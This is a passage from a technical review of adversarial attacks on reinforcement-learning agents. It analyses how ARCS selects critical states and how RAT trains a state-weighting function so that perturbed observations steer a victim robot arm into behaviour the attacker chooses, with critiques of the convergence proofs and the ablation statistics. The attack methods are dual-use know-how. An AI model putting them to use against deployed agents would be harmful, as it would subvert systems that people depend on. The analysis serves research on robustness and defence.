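and the one for the lower limit has the same form with $C_2-N$ in place of $N-C_1$. The coefficient $d_1$ is 5, and the multiplier $\nu_1$ rises during training for as long as $N$ is too high. With $\nu_1=0$, selecting 44 states costs $(5\times4)^2/10=40$, while selecting 40 or fewer costs nothing. A small excess costs little at first, but becomes more expensive if it persists.

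Jiang and colleagues then compared the selected states with an equal number of random ones. In three humanoid games and three motorway manoeuvres, they forced random actions in those states and recorded how often the victim failed. The table lists the failure rates, starting with the task where selection made the most difference.

| Task | Selected states | Random states | Undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
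| Kick-And-Defend | 83% | 51% | 48% |
| Merging from a slip road | 72% | 47% | 43% |
| Leaving the motorway | 70% | 45% | 39% |
| Another car cutting in | 68% | 46% | 41% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 79% | 57% | 52% |
| Sumo-Human | 88% | 68% | 65% |

Attacking random states raised the failure rate by 3 to 6 points, while attacking selected states raised it by 23 to 35. The paper gives no error ranges, but the difference is large and similar in all six tasks. This difference is better evidence of good selection than the size of the damage alone. Each task needs its own control because the effect of attacking random states varies greatly between tasks. The Pong agent, for example, lost about 55 points when 30 random states were attacked.

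### Using the selected states in the attacker's reward

The attacker itself, an opponent or another car, first trains on a reward function $R$ written by the language model GPT-4o, and then on

$$R_{\text{total}}=R+\lambda\,(\Delta A-\Delta O)\,(1-\pi_M),\qquad \lambda=0.3.$$

Since $\pi_M$ is 0 in critical states and 1 elsewhere, the bonus applies only in critical states. It comes from two networks, one that predicts the victim's next observation and one that predicts its action. $\Delta O$ is the distance between the predicted and actual next observations. $\Delta A$ is the distance between the victim's actual next action and the action predicted from the predicted observation. ARCS updates its selection of critical states after every ten attacker updates.

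This second stage raised the attacker's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, for example from 60% to 65% in Sumo-Human and from 53% to 60% in the merging task. The baseline is the same attacker before the second stage, so some of the gain may come from longer training. A control that gave the same bonus in random states would show how much the choice of states contributes.

The definition of the bonus may also explain why the gain is small. If the prediction networks were perfect and used the attacker's actual action, their predictions would match what happened, and both distances would be zero for a deterministic victim. The bonus as written therefore at least partly measures prediction error and randomness in behaviour, not just the attacker's influence on the victim.

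### Random actions and small changes to observations

All these tests force the victim's actions, but an observation attacker can cause only the actions that a disturbance within $\varepsilon$ can provoke. Suppose a victim always takes the first of four actions. In state X, the action values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, so a random action lowers the return by 7.5 on average. In state Y, they are 10, 10, 10 and 0, so a random action lowers it by 2.5. If no permitted disturbance changes the action in X, but one in Y makes the victim take the last action, then attacking the observation has no effect on the return in X and lowers it by 10 in Y. Weights learned from random actions would rank X above Y, although Y matters more to this attacker.

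The gap may be especially wide in the humanoid games, where a random action sets the forces at 17 joints arbitrarily and can easily knock the robot over. A slightly altered observation may change those forces only a little. Guo and colleagues leave attacks on observations at the selected steps to future work.

An attacker could narrow the gap by searching for the most harmful permitted disturbance in each selected state, then reranking the states by the damage it causes. This would remove poor targets such as X, but it would not recover a state such as Y if the first selection missed it. RAT learns its weights together with an attacker that alters observations, so the weights can depend on the effects of the attacker's disturbances.

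## Training a weighting function together with the attacker

Most of the attacks described so far try to lower the victim's reward, but Bai and colleagues want to make the victim do something specific. In their example of a robot that collects coins, an attack that lowers its reward keeps it away from the coins, while a targeted attack could steer it into a bomb. In most of their experiments, the victim is a simulated robot arm that has learned a task such as opening a window, and the attacker tries to make it close the window instead.

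RAT trains four parts at the same time. A reward model predicts how well a piece of behaviour matches the attacker's goal, and an intention policy learns behaviour that matches it. The attacker disturbs the victim's observations so that the victim acts like the intention policy. The weighting function $h(s)$ sets how much each state counts in the attacker's training.

### From preferences to an intention policy

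It is hard to write a reward formula for a goal such as "dance on one leg", but easy to recognise which of two attempts comes closer. RAT therefore shows a teacher two short segments of behaviour, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and asks which is better. The reward model $\hat r$ predicts the answer from the rewards it assigns to the steps of each segment:

$$P[\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1]=\frac{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)}{\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^0_t,a^0_t)+\exp\sum_t\hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}.$$

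If the predicted rewards add up to 3 in one segment and 2 in the other, the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the teacher prefers the first. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the teacher's actual answers more probable. In the robot-arm experiments the teacher was a script that always answered correctly, so the results don't show how well RAT works when a human teacher makes mistakes.

The intention policy $\pi_\theta$ learns to earn these predicted rewards with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which also learns action values $Q_\phi(s,a)$. SAC trains the policy to minimise

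$$\mathbb E_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\mu\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-Q_\phi(s,a)\big],$$

where the temperature $\mu$ sets how much the algorithm values randomness. The intention policy controls the robot directly, which is possible only in the attacker's own simulator. It demonstrates the wanted behaviour but not how to provoke it through false observations. It plays the same part as the "deceptive" policy of Qiaoben and colleagues, but training it does not require the victim's reward.

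In the training episodes, the disturbed victim acts first, and the intention policy takes over at a random time. A weak attacker rarely brings the victim near the desired behaviour, so its own episodes would contain few of the states it must eventually handle. Bai and colleagues blame this kind of mismatch for the low success of the reinforcement-learning attackers they compared with RAT.

The switch also affects which states the attacker sees. If the switch were equally likely at every step of a 100-step episode, the disturbed victim would still be acting at step 10 in about 90% of episodes, but at step 90 in only about 10%. Late states would then come mostly from the intention policy, although in a real attack the disturbed victim acts until the end.

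### The weighted loss that trains the attacker

The attacker $\pi_\alpha$ turns a state $s$ into the false observation $\tilde s=s+\varepsilon\Delta$, where each component of $\Delta$ lies between −1 and 1. Let $\pi_{\nu\circ\alpha}(\cdot\mid s)$ be the victim's behaviour when it receives $\tilde s$ instead of $s$. The gap between this behaviour and the intended one is the KL divergence

$$D_s(\alpha)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\nu\circ\alpha}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\nu\circ\alpha}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\nu\circ\alpha}(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right].$$

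The order of the two policies in the divergence matters. Suppose the intention policy reaches for a handle from the left or the right with equal probability. A victim that always goes left has a divergence of only $\log 2\approx0.69$, while a victim that always takes an action the intention policy chooses 1% of the time has a divergence of $\log 100\approx4.6$. The attacker can therefore keep the divergence low by making the victim do the task in just one acceptable way.

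The inner loss weights these gaps and averages them over the stored states, whose occupancy is $d(s)$:

$$\mathcal L(\alpha;\omega,\theta)=\sum_s d(s)\,h_\omega(s)\,D_s(\alpha),$$

where $\omega$ stands for the parameters of the weighting function. Minimising this loss by gradient descent means differentiating through the victim's network, so RAT is a white-box attack. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, criticise earlier behaviour-targeted attacks for this requirement. Their own attack imitates demonstrations of the wanted behaviour and works with limited access to the victim.

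To see what the weights do to the loss, let $C=\sum_s d(s)h_\omega(s)$ and define a new distribution over states, $d_h(s)=d(s)h_\omega(s)/C$. Then

$$\mathcal L(\alpha;\omega,\theta)=C\sum_s d_h(s)\,D_s(\alpha).$$

The weighted loss is a constant times an unweighted loss under the occupancy $d_h$, which is what Bai and colleagues mean by adjusting the state occupancy. Weighting does not change the stored data, so it cannot make up for a state that is missing from them. The occupancy $d_h$ may also be one that no policy could produce, since a state can receive a large weight even if the states leading to it receive almost none.

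The factor $C$ is constant only if the weights stay fixed while the attacker's parameters change. Doubling every weight leaves $d_h$ unchanged but doubles the attacker's gradient step, so changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the learning rate.

The weights matter because one network produces the disturbances for all states and training stops after a limited number of steps. A better disturbance in one state can therefore mean a weaker one in another, and the weights influence which of them improves. If the attacker could choose the best disturbance for each state separately, every set of positive weights would have the same solution.

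### How the outer loss changes a weight

The weights need a goal of their own, because an attacker could always lower the inner loss by setting them all to zero. RAT judges the attacker with an outer loss:

$$J(\alpha)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi_{\nu\circ\alpha}}\big[\mu\log\pi_{\nu\circ\alpha}(a\mid s)-Q_\phi(s,a)\big].$$

This is the loss that SAC uses for the intention policy, except that the disturbed victim now chooses the actions. $Q_\phi(s,a)$ estimates the predicted reward if the victim takes action $a$ and then follows the intention policy. This estimate is suitable when the attacker is strong enough to make the victim imitate the intention policy closely. With a weaker attacker, the victim deviates from that policy, so $Q_\phi$ will tend to overestimate the reward that follows.

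The two losses form a bi-level problem:

$$\min_\omega J(\alpha(\omega))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\alpha(\omega)=\arg\min_\alpha\mathcal L(\alpha;\omega,\theta).$$

Taken literally, this would mean training an attacker to completion for every change in the weights. RAT replaces the full training with one gradient step. For a batch of states, with the division by batch size included in the step size $\eta$, the step is

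$$\hat\alpha(\omega)=\alpha_t-\eta\sum_s h_\omega(s)\,\nabla_\alpha D_s(\alpha_t).$$

Increasing the weight of $s$ by a small amount $\delta$ moves $\hat\alpha$ by $-\eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\alpha D_s(\alpha_t)$. The effect of this movement on the outer loss is its product with the outer gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\omega J(\hat\alpha(\omega))=-\eta\sum_s f(s)\,\nabla_\omega h_\omega(s),\qquad f(s)=\nabla_{\hat\alpha}J(\hat\alpha)^{\top}\,\nabla_\alpha D_s(\alpha_t).$$

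A step of gradient descent on the outer loss, with step size $\beta$, then gives

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t+\eta\beta\sum_s f(s)\,\nabla_\omega h_\omega(s).$$

The value $f(s)$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that reducing the gap in state $s$ also reduces the outer loss. The update then pushes the weight of $s$ up. If $f(s)$ is negative, it pushes the weight down. (This is the definition from RAT's appendix. The main text includes the factor $-\eta$ in $f(s)$, which reverses its sign.)

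### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has two parameters, the batch contains two states, A and B, and the outer gradient is $(1, 0.5)$. Both state weights start at 1 and can change freely, and the step sizes are $\eta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $D_s$ | $(0.8, 0.2)$ | $(-0.6, 0.4)$ |
| $f(s)$ | $0.8+0.1=0.9$ | $-0.6+0.2=-0.4$ |
| New weight | $1+0.1\times0.9=1.09$ | $1-0.1\times0.4=0.96$ |

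With equal weights, one attacker step lowers the outer loss by about 0.050. The new weights increase this reduction to about 0.060 because they give A more influence on the step.

One network computes all of RAT's weights, so they cannot be set independently. If the network could not distinguish A from B, it would give them the same weight. The update would then add the two products, and both weights would rise to 1.05, even though training on B raises the outer loss.

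Suppose that in another state, C, the victim's next action decides the episode, but the attacker already makes the victim act exactly as intended. The gradient of $D_C$ is zero, so $f(C)=0$ and no training signal raises the weight of C. The result is the same if no permitted disturbance changes the victim's behaviour in C. This second case shows an advantage over weights learned from random actions, which can be high in states that an observation attacker cannot exploit. The first case shows that RAT's weights depend on what the attacker can still learn, which may have little to do with how much the victim's action affects the outcome.

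### Why these weights do not choose when to attack

RAT disturbs the victim at every step, keeping each change within the size limit $\varepsilon$, so its weights determine how much each state counts in training rather than which steps to attack. After training, the attacker can produce its disturbances without computing $h(s)$.

An attacker with a limited number of attacks could still try $h$ as a switch, disturbing the victim only when $h(s_t)$ reaches a threshold, but this may work poorly for three reasons. A state's weight may be low because the attacker learned to handle that state early, so the switch would skip a state where the disturbance works well. The attacker has also trained with the ability to act at every step. If it pauses, the victim returns to its own task and may reopen the window it has just closed. Finally, the best decision depends on the number of attacks left, but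 $h(s)$ does not depend on that number.

A test of the switch would have to keep the trained attacker and the number of attacked steps the same, and vary only how the steps are chosen. Attacking the steps with the highest weights should work better than attacking random ones. It should also work better than attacking the steps where the victim's undisturbed action differs most from the intended one, since an attacker can find those without training a weighting function. A high success rate for RAT with disturbances at every step does not establish either advantage.

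### Learned weights for training examples

The method comes from image classification, where training sets often contain wrong labels or too few examples of some classes. Older weighting rules contradict one another. Giving less weight to examples with a high loss helps when some labels are wrong, because those examples are probably the mislabeled ones, but giving them more weight helps when some classes are rare, because they probably belong to those classes.

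*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) uses a small set of clean examples to determine the weights of the training examples. At each training step, the method calculates how slightly increasing the weight of each example in the batch would change the loss on the clean set. It gives zero weight to examples that would raise this loss and scales the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the example above, this rule would give A all the weight and B none. The scaling keeps the weights from changing the effective learning rate, a safeguard that RAT's published formulas lack. The extra calculations roughly triple the training time.

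These weights apply to only one batch. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie et al., 2019) instead trains a small network to compute them. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units, takes an example's current loss as its only input and returns a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier first takes a provisional step, the weighting network is updated to improve the result on clean data, and the classifier then repeats the step from the same starting point with the new weights. RAT's update for $\omega$ has the same form, but its weighting function receives the state, so it can give different weights to two states with the same loss. Shu and colleagues avoided richer inputs because they considered weighting functions that use them hard to reproduce.

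Liu, Bai and two colleagues (2022) applied this approach to learning from preferences in *Meta-Reward-Net*, and all four later worked on RAT. Their outer problem adjusts a reward model. A copy of the action-value network takes one provisional update step using the model's rewards, and the outer loss measures how well the updated values predict the teacher's preferences.

| Method | What the outer problem learns | What the inner problem trains | What the outer loss measures |
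|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | A weight for each example in a batch | Image classifier | Errors on clean examples |
| Shu and colleagues | A function from loss to weight | Image classifier | Errors on clean examples |
| *Meta-Reward-Net* | A reward model | Action values | Disagreement with the teacher |
| Bai and colleagues | A function from state to weight | Attacker | Learned action values on stored states |

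The three earlier methods check their results against outside information, either clean labels or a teacher's answers. Ren and colleagues call the weighting problem "inherently ill-defined" without an unbiased test set. RAT's outer loss instead relies on an action-value network that is still being trained, and it uses the same stored states as the inner loss. Preferences affect the weights only through that network, so any errors in the network affect the weights too.

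### When equal weights are already best

RAT's two losses are more alike than they look. For each state, let

$$q(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_\phi(s,a)/\mu}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then $Q_\phi(s,a)=\mu\log q(a\mid s)+\mu\log Z(s)$, and substituting this into the outer loss gives

$$J(\alpha)=\mu\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\nu\circ\alpha}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]-\mu\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d}\big[\log Z(s)\big].$$

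The last term does not depend on the attacker. The same calculation for the intention policy shows that SAC's loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta=q$. If the intention policy reaches this optimum, the outer loss is $\mu$ times the inner loss with every weight equal to 1, plus a constant. An attacker trained to completion with equal weights then minimises the outer loss, so no weighting function can improve on it.

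*A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) proves a general result that supports the same conclusion. When both levels use the same loss, one optimal weighting weights each example by the ratio of its frequency in the test data to its frequency in the training data. Both of RAT's losses average over the same stored states, so this ratio is 1 for every state.

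Even without weights, critical states would still have more influence than others in this ideal case because of the KL divergence itself. Suppose the values of two actions differ by $g$. The divergence is then exactly $g/\mu$ higher if the victim always takes the worse action than if it always takes the better one. A mistake that loses 2 points of predicted reward therefore counts twenty times as much as one that loses 0.1.

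Real training falls short of the ideal. For continuous actions, SAC usually gives the policy a simple bell-shaped distribution, while $q$ may have several peaks. The intention policy also lags behind its changing action values, and no attacker trains to completion. Learned weights could compensate for some of these errors or speed up training, but they could do both without being highest at critical states.

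### What one gradient step leaves out

The one-step approximation can also get the direction of a weight change wrong. For an inner problem solved to completion, Ivanova and Ablin derive a gradient that replaces $f(s)$ with

$$\nabla J^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla D_s,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the inner loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In a direction with little curvature, a small but lasting change in the weights moves the final solution a long way. A single step does not reveal this.

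Suppose the inner loss in the worked example has a curvature of 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. Practical algorithms apply the formula at the current parameters, which here changes the outer gradient from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(1, 5)$. The product for A becomes 1.8, and the product for B changes from −0.4 to 1.4. The full calculation would therefore raise B's weight, whereas the one-step version lowers it. The formula assumes that the inner loss has a single minimum, which is not true of neural networks, so it helps show what the one-step version omits but is not a method for implementing RAT.

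Experiments have produced mixed evidence on how much such short-sightedness matters. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) tuned learning rates by looking a limited number of training steps ahead. Even with a horizon of 100 steps, the chosen rates were too small by several orders of magnitude. *Online Hyperparameter Meta-Learning with Hypergradient Distillation* (2021) also found that longer horizons generally improved results. But *Meta-Learning to Improve Pre-Training* (2021) lists several studies that used a single step without noticing much bias, and it argues that the problem mainly affects settings such as the learning rate. The problem would then partly apply to RAT's weights, because their overall level acts as a learning rate. Scaling the weights to a fixed average would remove this part of the problem, but not the errors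 in their ranking.

Training the weights and the model at the same time can also concentrate the weight on too few examples. Ivanova and Ablin fitted a linear model to two clusters of points, only the first of which was relevant to the test data. When they solved the inner problem exactly at each stage, the relevant points received nearly equal weights and the others almost none. Joint training left only a few points with any weight, which made the model less accurate. The effect was worse when the weights changed quickly relative to the model. A weighting that puts everything on one example is always a stationary point of their weight updates.

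RAT may be less prone to this collapse, because its weighting network cannot easily give neighbouring states very different weights. The effective number of states, $(\sum_s h(s))^2/\sum_s h(s)^2$, is a simple check for collapse. If 10 states out of 100 have a weight of 10 and the rest have 0.1, the effective number is about 12, so the attacker would in effect be learning from little more than a tenth of its data.

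### What the convergence theorems prove

Bai and colleagues give two theorems about training. They assume that the outer loss is smooth with constant $K$, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $K$ times the distance moved, and that the gradients of both losses are at most $\rho$ in size. For a run of $T$ steps, the step sizes are

$$\eta_t=\min\Big\{1,\frac{c_1}{T}\Big\},\qquad\beta_t=\min\Big\{\frac1K,\frac{c_2}{\sqrt T}\Big\},$$

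with $c_1<T$ and $c_2\le\sqrt T/K$. The first theorem concerns the weights and the second the attacker:

$$\min_{1\le t\le T}\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_\omega J(\alpha_{t+1}(\omega_t))\|^2\big]\le O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt T}\Big),\qquad\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_\alpha\mathcal L(\alpha_t;\omega_t)\|^2\big]=0.$$

Both gradients are supposed to approach zero, so that training reaches a stationary point of each loss. *Meta-Weight-Net* and *Meta-Reward-Net* contain nearly identical theorems, with the same dependence on $T$.

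The first theorem holds trivially because the gradient with respect to $\omega$ contains the attacker's step size, $\eta = c_1/T$, as a factor. If the gradients of the weighting function and of each $D_s$ are also bounded, the squared size of this gradient is at most of order $1/T^2$, far below the theorem's bound of order $1/\sqrt T$. This is true from the first step, even if neither the attacker nor the weighting function has learned anything. A longer run makes the gradient smaller only because it makes the attacker's steps smaller.

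Those small steps undermine the second theorem. Each one moves the attacker's parameters by at most $\rho c_1/T$, so the whole run moves them by at most $\rho c_1$, however long it lasts. For example, suppose an attacker has one parameter $\alpha$ that starts at 1, an inner loss of $\alpha^2/2$, a fixed weight of 1 and $c_1=1$. Each step multiplies $\alpha$ by $1-1/T$. After $T$ steps, $\alpha$ and the gradient are both about $1/e\approx0.37$, and increasing $T$ from a thousand to a million barely changes this. This example would converge if training continued beyond $T$ steps with the same step size, but with random batches, the noise in each step would keep the gradient from settling at zero.

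The weights move even less because their update contains both step sizes. Under the same bounds, their total movement over the run is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, so the weighting function would barely change in a very long run that followed the theorem's conditions.

The usual remedy is to let the step sizes shrink during training, with $t$ in place of $T$. The proof of the second theorem in *Meta-Weight-Net* requires the step sizes of the classifier, which corresponds to the attacker here, to have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Steps of $c_1/t$ meet this requirement, but steps of $c_1/T$ add up to only $c_1$. The theorems also set a condition on the sums of $\beta_t$ and $\beta_t^2$, printed as "$\le\infty$", which any sequence satisfies. If this was meant to require a finite sum of squares, replacing $T$ with $t$ violates it, because the squares of $c_2/\sqrt t$ add up like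 $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which grows without limit. *CMW-Net* (2022), a follow-up to *Meta-Weight-Net*, restates the theorems with both step sizes of order $1/\sqrt T$, which lets the model move further in longer runs.

Ren and colleagues prove a more informative result about their own method. They bound the gradient of the clean-data loss with respect to the model's parameters, which does not shrink just because the steps do. They also show that this loss never rises if the learning rate is small enough and each step uses the whole clean set. RAT has no fixed measure of this kind because its intention policy, action values and stored states all change during training, and the theorems do not account for these changes.

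Even with corrected step sizes, a zero gradient with respect to $\omega$ would not show that the weights mark critical states. The gradient is also zero if the attacker has reached a stationary point of the outer loss, because $f(s)$ is then zero in every state, whatever the weights. It is zero if the contributions of different states cancel out, or if the weighting network has saturated and no longer responds to small changes in its parameters. In the ideal case where $\pi_\theta=q$ and the attacker has trained to completion, a network that gives every state the same weight is also at a stationary point.

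## How much the weighting function adds to the attack

Experiments are needed to show whether learned weights improve an attack, because convergence theorems do not. Bai and colleagues compare the complete RAT attack with other attackers, and they also remove one part of RAT at a time. Only the removal tests can show what the weights contribute.

### The robot-arm tasks

The main experiments use eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-world: locking and unlocking a door, and opening and closing a window, a drawer and a faucet. Each victim trained on its own task for a million steps with Soft Actor-Critic. The attacker may change each component of the observation by at most $\varepsilon=0.1$.

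In one of the two scenarios, "manipulation", the attacker tries to make the arm move an object to a place far from the victim's target, and succeeds if the object ends up within 5 cm of the attacker's target. In the other, "opposite", the attacker tries to make the victim do the reverse of the task it has learned.

Bai and colleagues compare RAT with two attackers that do not weight states. SA-RL, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, uses reinforcement learning to train a network that outputs the false observation directly. In PA-AD, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, a "director" learns in which direction to push the victim's policy, and an "actor" computes a false observation that pushes it that way.

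Both baseline attackers were designed to lower the victim's reward. To give them RAT's goal instead, Bai and colleagues trained them on rewards predicted by a model trained on the scripted teacher's preferences, with the same number of labels for every method. They also trained a second version of each on the true reward for the target behaviour, so that errors in the reward model could not explain any failure of that version.

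### Success rates of the complete attack

The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Scenario and task | RAT | SA-RL, learned rewards | SA-RL, true rewards | PA-AD, learned rewards | PA-AD, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: Door Lock | 87.0 | 39.5 | 76.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Manipulation: Window Close | 72.5 | 23.5 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Manipulation: Drawer Close | 76.0 | 4.0 | 57.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
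| Manipulation: Faucet Close | 91.0 | 4.5 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opposite: Door Lock | 99.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Opposite: Window Close | 99.0 | 20.0 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 38.5 |
| Opposite: Drawer Close | 92.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 88.5 |
| Opposite: Faucet Close | 96.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 19.0 |

RAT did best in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Window Close in the manipulation scenario, where SA-RL with true rewards succeeded in 99.0% of episodes and RAT in 72.5%. Random disturbances never succeeded in more than 5.5% of episodes.

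In the manipulation scenario, RAT averaged 82% and SA-RL with true rewards averaged 75%. This lead is uncertain because RAT's standard deviation was 40 points in Window Close and 25 in Drawer Close. In the opposite scenario, RAT averaged 97% and SA-RL averaged 40%, a much more convincing difference.

Replacing learned rewards with true ones raised SA-RL's average in the manipulation scenario from 18% to 75%, so errors in the reward model explain much of its weakness there. RAT did well with rewards learned from the same number of labels. PA-AD, however, did better with learned rewards than with true ones in three of the four opposite tasks. True rewards should guide training at least as well, so this result may come from random variation between training runs or poor tuning.

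Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, which are policies that learn from stored data by treating control as sequence prediction. Still images show a simulated cheetah running backwards and doing a push-up, and a two-legged walker standing on one foot and dancing. The images show that the attack can produce unusual behaviour, but they come without success rates or a comparison with an attacker that doesn't use the weights.

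### The same baselines in a later study

Yamabe and colleagues did not run RAT, but they tested SA-RL and PA-AD with true rewards on similar opposite tasks. Their victims trained with PPO instead of Soft Actor-Critic, and their attackers had a larger limit of $\varepsilon=0.3$ in standardised units. Both studies include closing a window, a drawer and a faucet among the attacker's goals:

| Attacker's goal | SA-RL, Bai and colleagues | SA-RL, Yamabe and colleagues | PA-AD, Bai and colleagues | PA-AD, Yamabe and colleagues |
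|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 63% | 100% | 38.5% | 82% |
| Close the drawer | 81% | 100% | 88.5% | 68% |
| Close the faucet | 7% | 68% | 19% | 4% |

SA-RL was stronger in all three tasks in the later study, possibly because the disturbances were larger. Larger disturbances cannot explain why PA-AD was weaker in two of the tasks, so the victims or the details of training must also matter. RAT's lead over these baselines could therefore be much smaller, or larger, in another setting.

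The algorithm that trains the attacker is another variable. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) tests agents against SAC and PPO versions of SA-RL and PA-AD and records the worst score across all attacks. A comparison with RAT could likewise use the stronger version of each baseline.

Yamabe and colleagues also object that RAT usually needs thousands of labelled comparisons and three separate optimisation procedures. Their attack, which imitates recordings of the behaviour the attacker wants, averaged 58% success over ten tasks, the same as SA-RL with true rewards. This hardly changed when they reduced the number of recorded episodes from 20 to four. Neither attack weights states, so a fairly strong targeted attack does not need learned weights.

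### Removing one part at a time

Bai and colleagues removed the weighting function, the intention policy and the combined data collection one at a time to measure how much each contributes. In the combined data collection, the disturbed victim starts each training episode and the intention policy finishes it. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The drawer tasks belong to the manipulation scenario and the faucet tasks to the opposite scenario.

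| Version | Drawer Open | Drawer Close | Faucet Open | Faucet Close | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RAT | 99.1 | 80.9 | 84.4 | 95.1 | 89.9 |
| Without weights | 91.3 | 70.2 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 86.4 |
| Without combined data collection | 68.0 | 26.0 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 52.5 |
| Without intention policy | 21.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 10.7 |

The weights raised the success rate by 7.8 points in Drawer Open, 10.7 in Drawer Close and 1.0 in Faucet Close, and lowered it by 5.4 in Faucet Open. The average gain is about 3.5 points. Removing the combined data collection lowered the success rate by 37 points on average, and removing the intention policy lowered it by 79.

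The 3.5-point gain looks better as a share of the unweighted attack's failures. Without weights, the attack failed in 13.6% of episodes, so weighting prevents about a quarter of the failures. In Drawer Open, weighting reduced the failure rate from 8.7% to 0.9%. Harder tasks would be a better test, because tasks in which the unweighted attack already succeeds 90% of the time leave little room for improvement.

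The weights account for very little of RAT's lead over the other attackers. In Faucet Close, the best baseline succeeded in 32% of episodes, RAT without weights in 94.1%, and RAT with weights in 95.1%. The gain from weighting is similar in size to the 3 to 7 points that Jiang and colleagues obtained from a training bonus in critical states, although their attacker and tasks were different.

The 79-point drop from removing the intention policy is harder to interpret than the effect of removing the weights, which leaves the rest of the method intact. Without the intention policy, the inner loss has no behaviour to compare with the victim's, so the attacker must learn in some other way. The drop therefore reflects the difference between two training methods.

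The large effect of data collection is unsurprising, since weights cannot make up for states missing from the data. The weights might matter more when the data are poor, for example if only a few stored episodes contain successful attacks. Removing both the weights and the combined data collection would test this, since removing each one separately does not show how they interact.

Weights also cannot help in states where no permitted disturbance makes the victim take the intended action. Yamabe and colleagues tested an attack that searches at each step for the false observation that brings the victim's action closest to a target policy's. It succeeded in only 11% of episodes on average over their ten tasks, even with full access to the victim and $\varepsilon=0.3$. They attribute this partly to the gap between the two actions, which often stayed large after the search, and partly to the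 attack's failure to plan ahead.

### How certain the gain is

The ablation table gives no standard deviations, and five runs are few for measuring such a small difference. Bai and colleagues also report two success rates for the complete attack on the Drawer Close task, 76.0% in one table and 80.9% in another. That 4.9-point difference is larger than the average gain from the weights.

The main results table gives a rough idea of the spread. RAT's standard deviations there range from 0 to 40 points, with a median of about 11. If success rates in the ablation vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average gain over four tasks is

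$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{4\times5}}\approx3.2\text{ points},$$

almost as large as the gain itself. Detecting a true gain of 3.5 points with a probability of 80% would take about 32 runs of each version on every task. For Drawer Close alone, a standard deviation of 25 points would give the difference a standard error of about 16 points, more than the 10.7-point gain.

These calculations assume that the published spreads describe variation between training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Bai and colleagues say that the main results are averages over 30 episodes, but a single set of 30 episodes cannot produce a success rate of 0.5%. Evaluating more episodes from each trained attacker would reduce the error from variation between episodes, but not the error from variation between training runs.

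Differences between tasks add further uncertainty. Treating the four tasks as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about −8 to 15 points, so the ablation is compatible with a useful improvement, no improvement or a small loss.

Testing both versions of RAT from the same starting states would remove some of the noise from the comparison. Yamabe and colleagues found that with small disturbances, some episodes succeeded completely while others failed completely, probably because of how they started.

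### Perturbation size and number of labels

Bai and colleagues also varied the size limit $\varepsilon$ and the number of preference labels. All the attacks they compared improved as $\varepsilon$ grew, and RAT improved with more labels. On four drawer and faucet tasks, the learned rewards followed the true rewards fairly closely over time.

Neither result isolates the effect of the weights. More labels improve the reward model, which affects the intention policy, the action values and, through them, the weights. Larger disturbances let the attacker cause actions that smaller ones could not. Finding out when the weights help would require running RAT with and without them at each setting. They might help most when $\varepsilon$ is small, because the attacker then cannot match the intended behaviour everywhere and has more reason to concentrate on the states that matter.

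The test raises $\varepsilon$ while attacking every step, so it also does not show how many steps RAT needs to attack. Under a limit on total change, like the one Kumar and colleagues use, an attacker could disturb fewer steps more strongly, but the test does not show whether that would work better.

### Comparisons that would isolate the weights

Bai and colleagues compare learned weights only with no weighting, so part of the gain may come from a change in the effective learning rate rather than from which states receive high weights. A control with constant weights at the same average would rule this out.

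A stricter control would shuffle the learned weights among the states in each batch, which keeps their average and spread but breaks their connection to particular states. If shuffled weights worked as well as the learned ones, the gain would come from the size or variability of the updates. Random weights drawn from a similar distribution would test much the same thing.

A simple advantage score would test whether the weights need a learned function at all. RAT already has the networks to calculate

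$$u(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}[Q_\phi(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)}[Q_\phi(s,a)],$$

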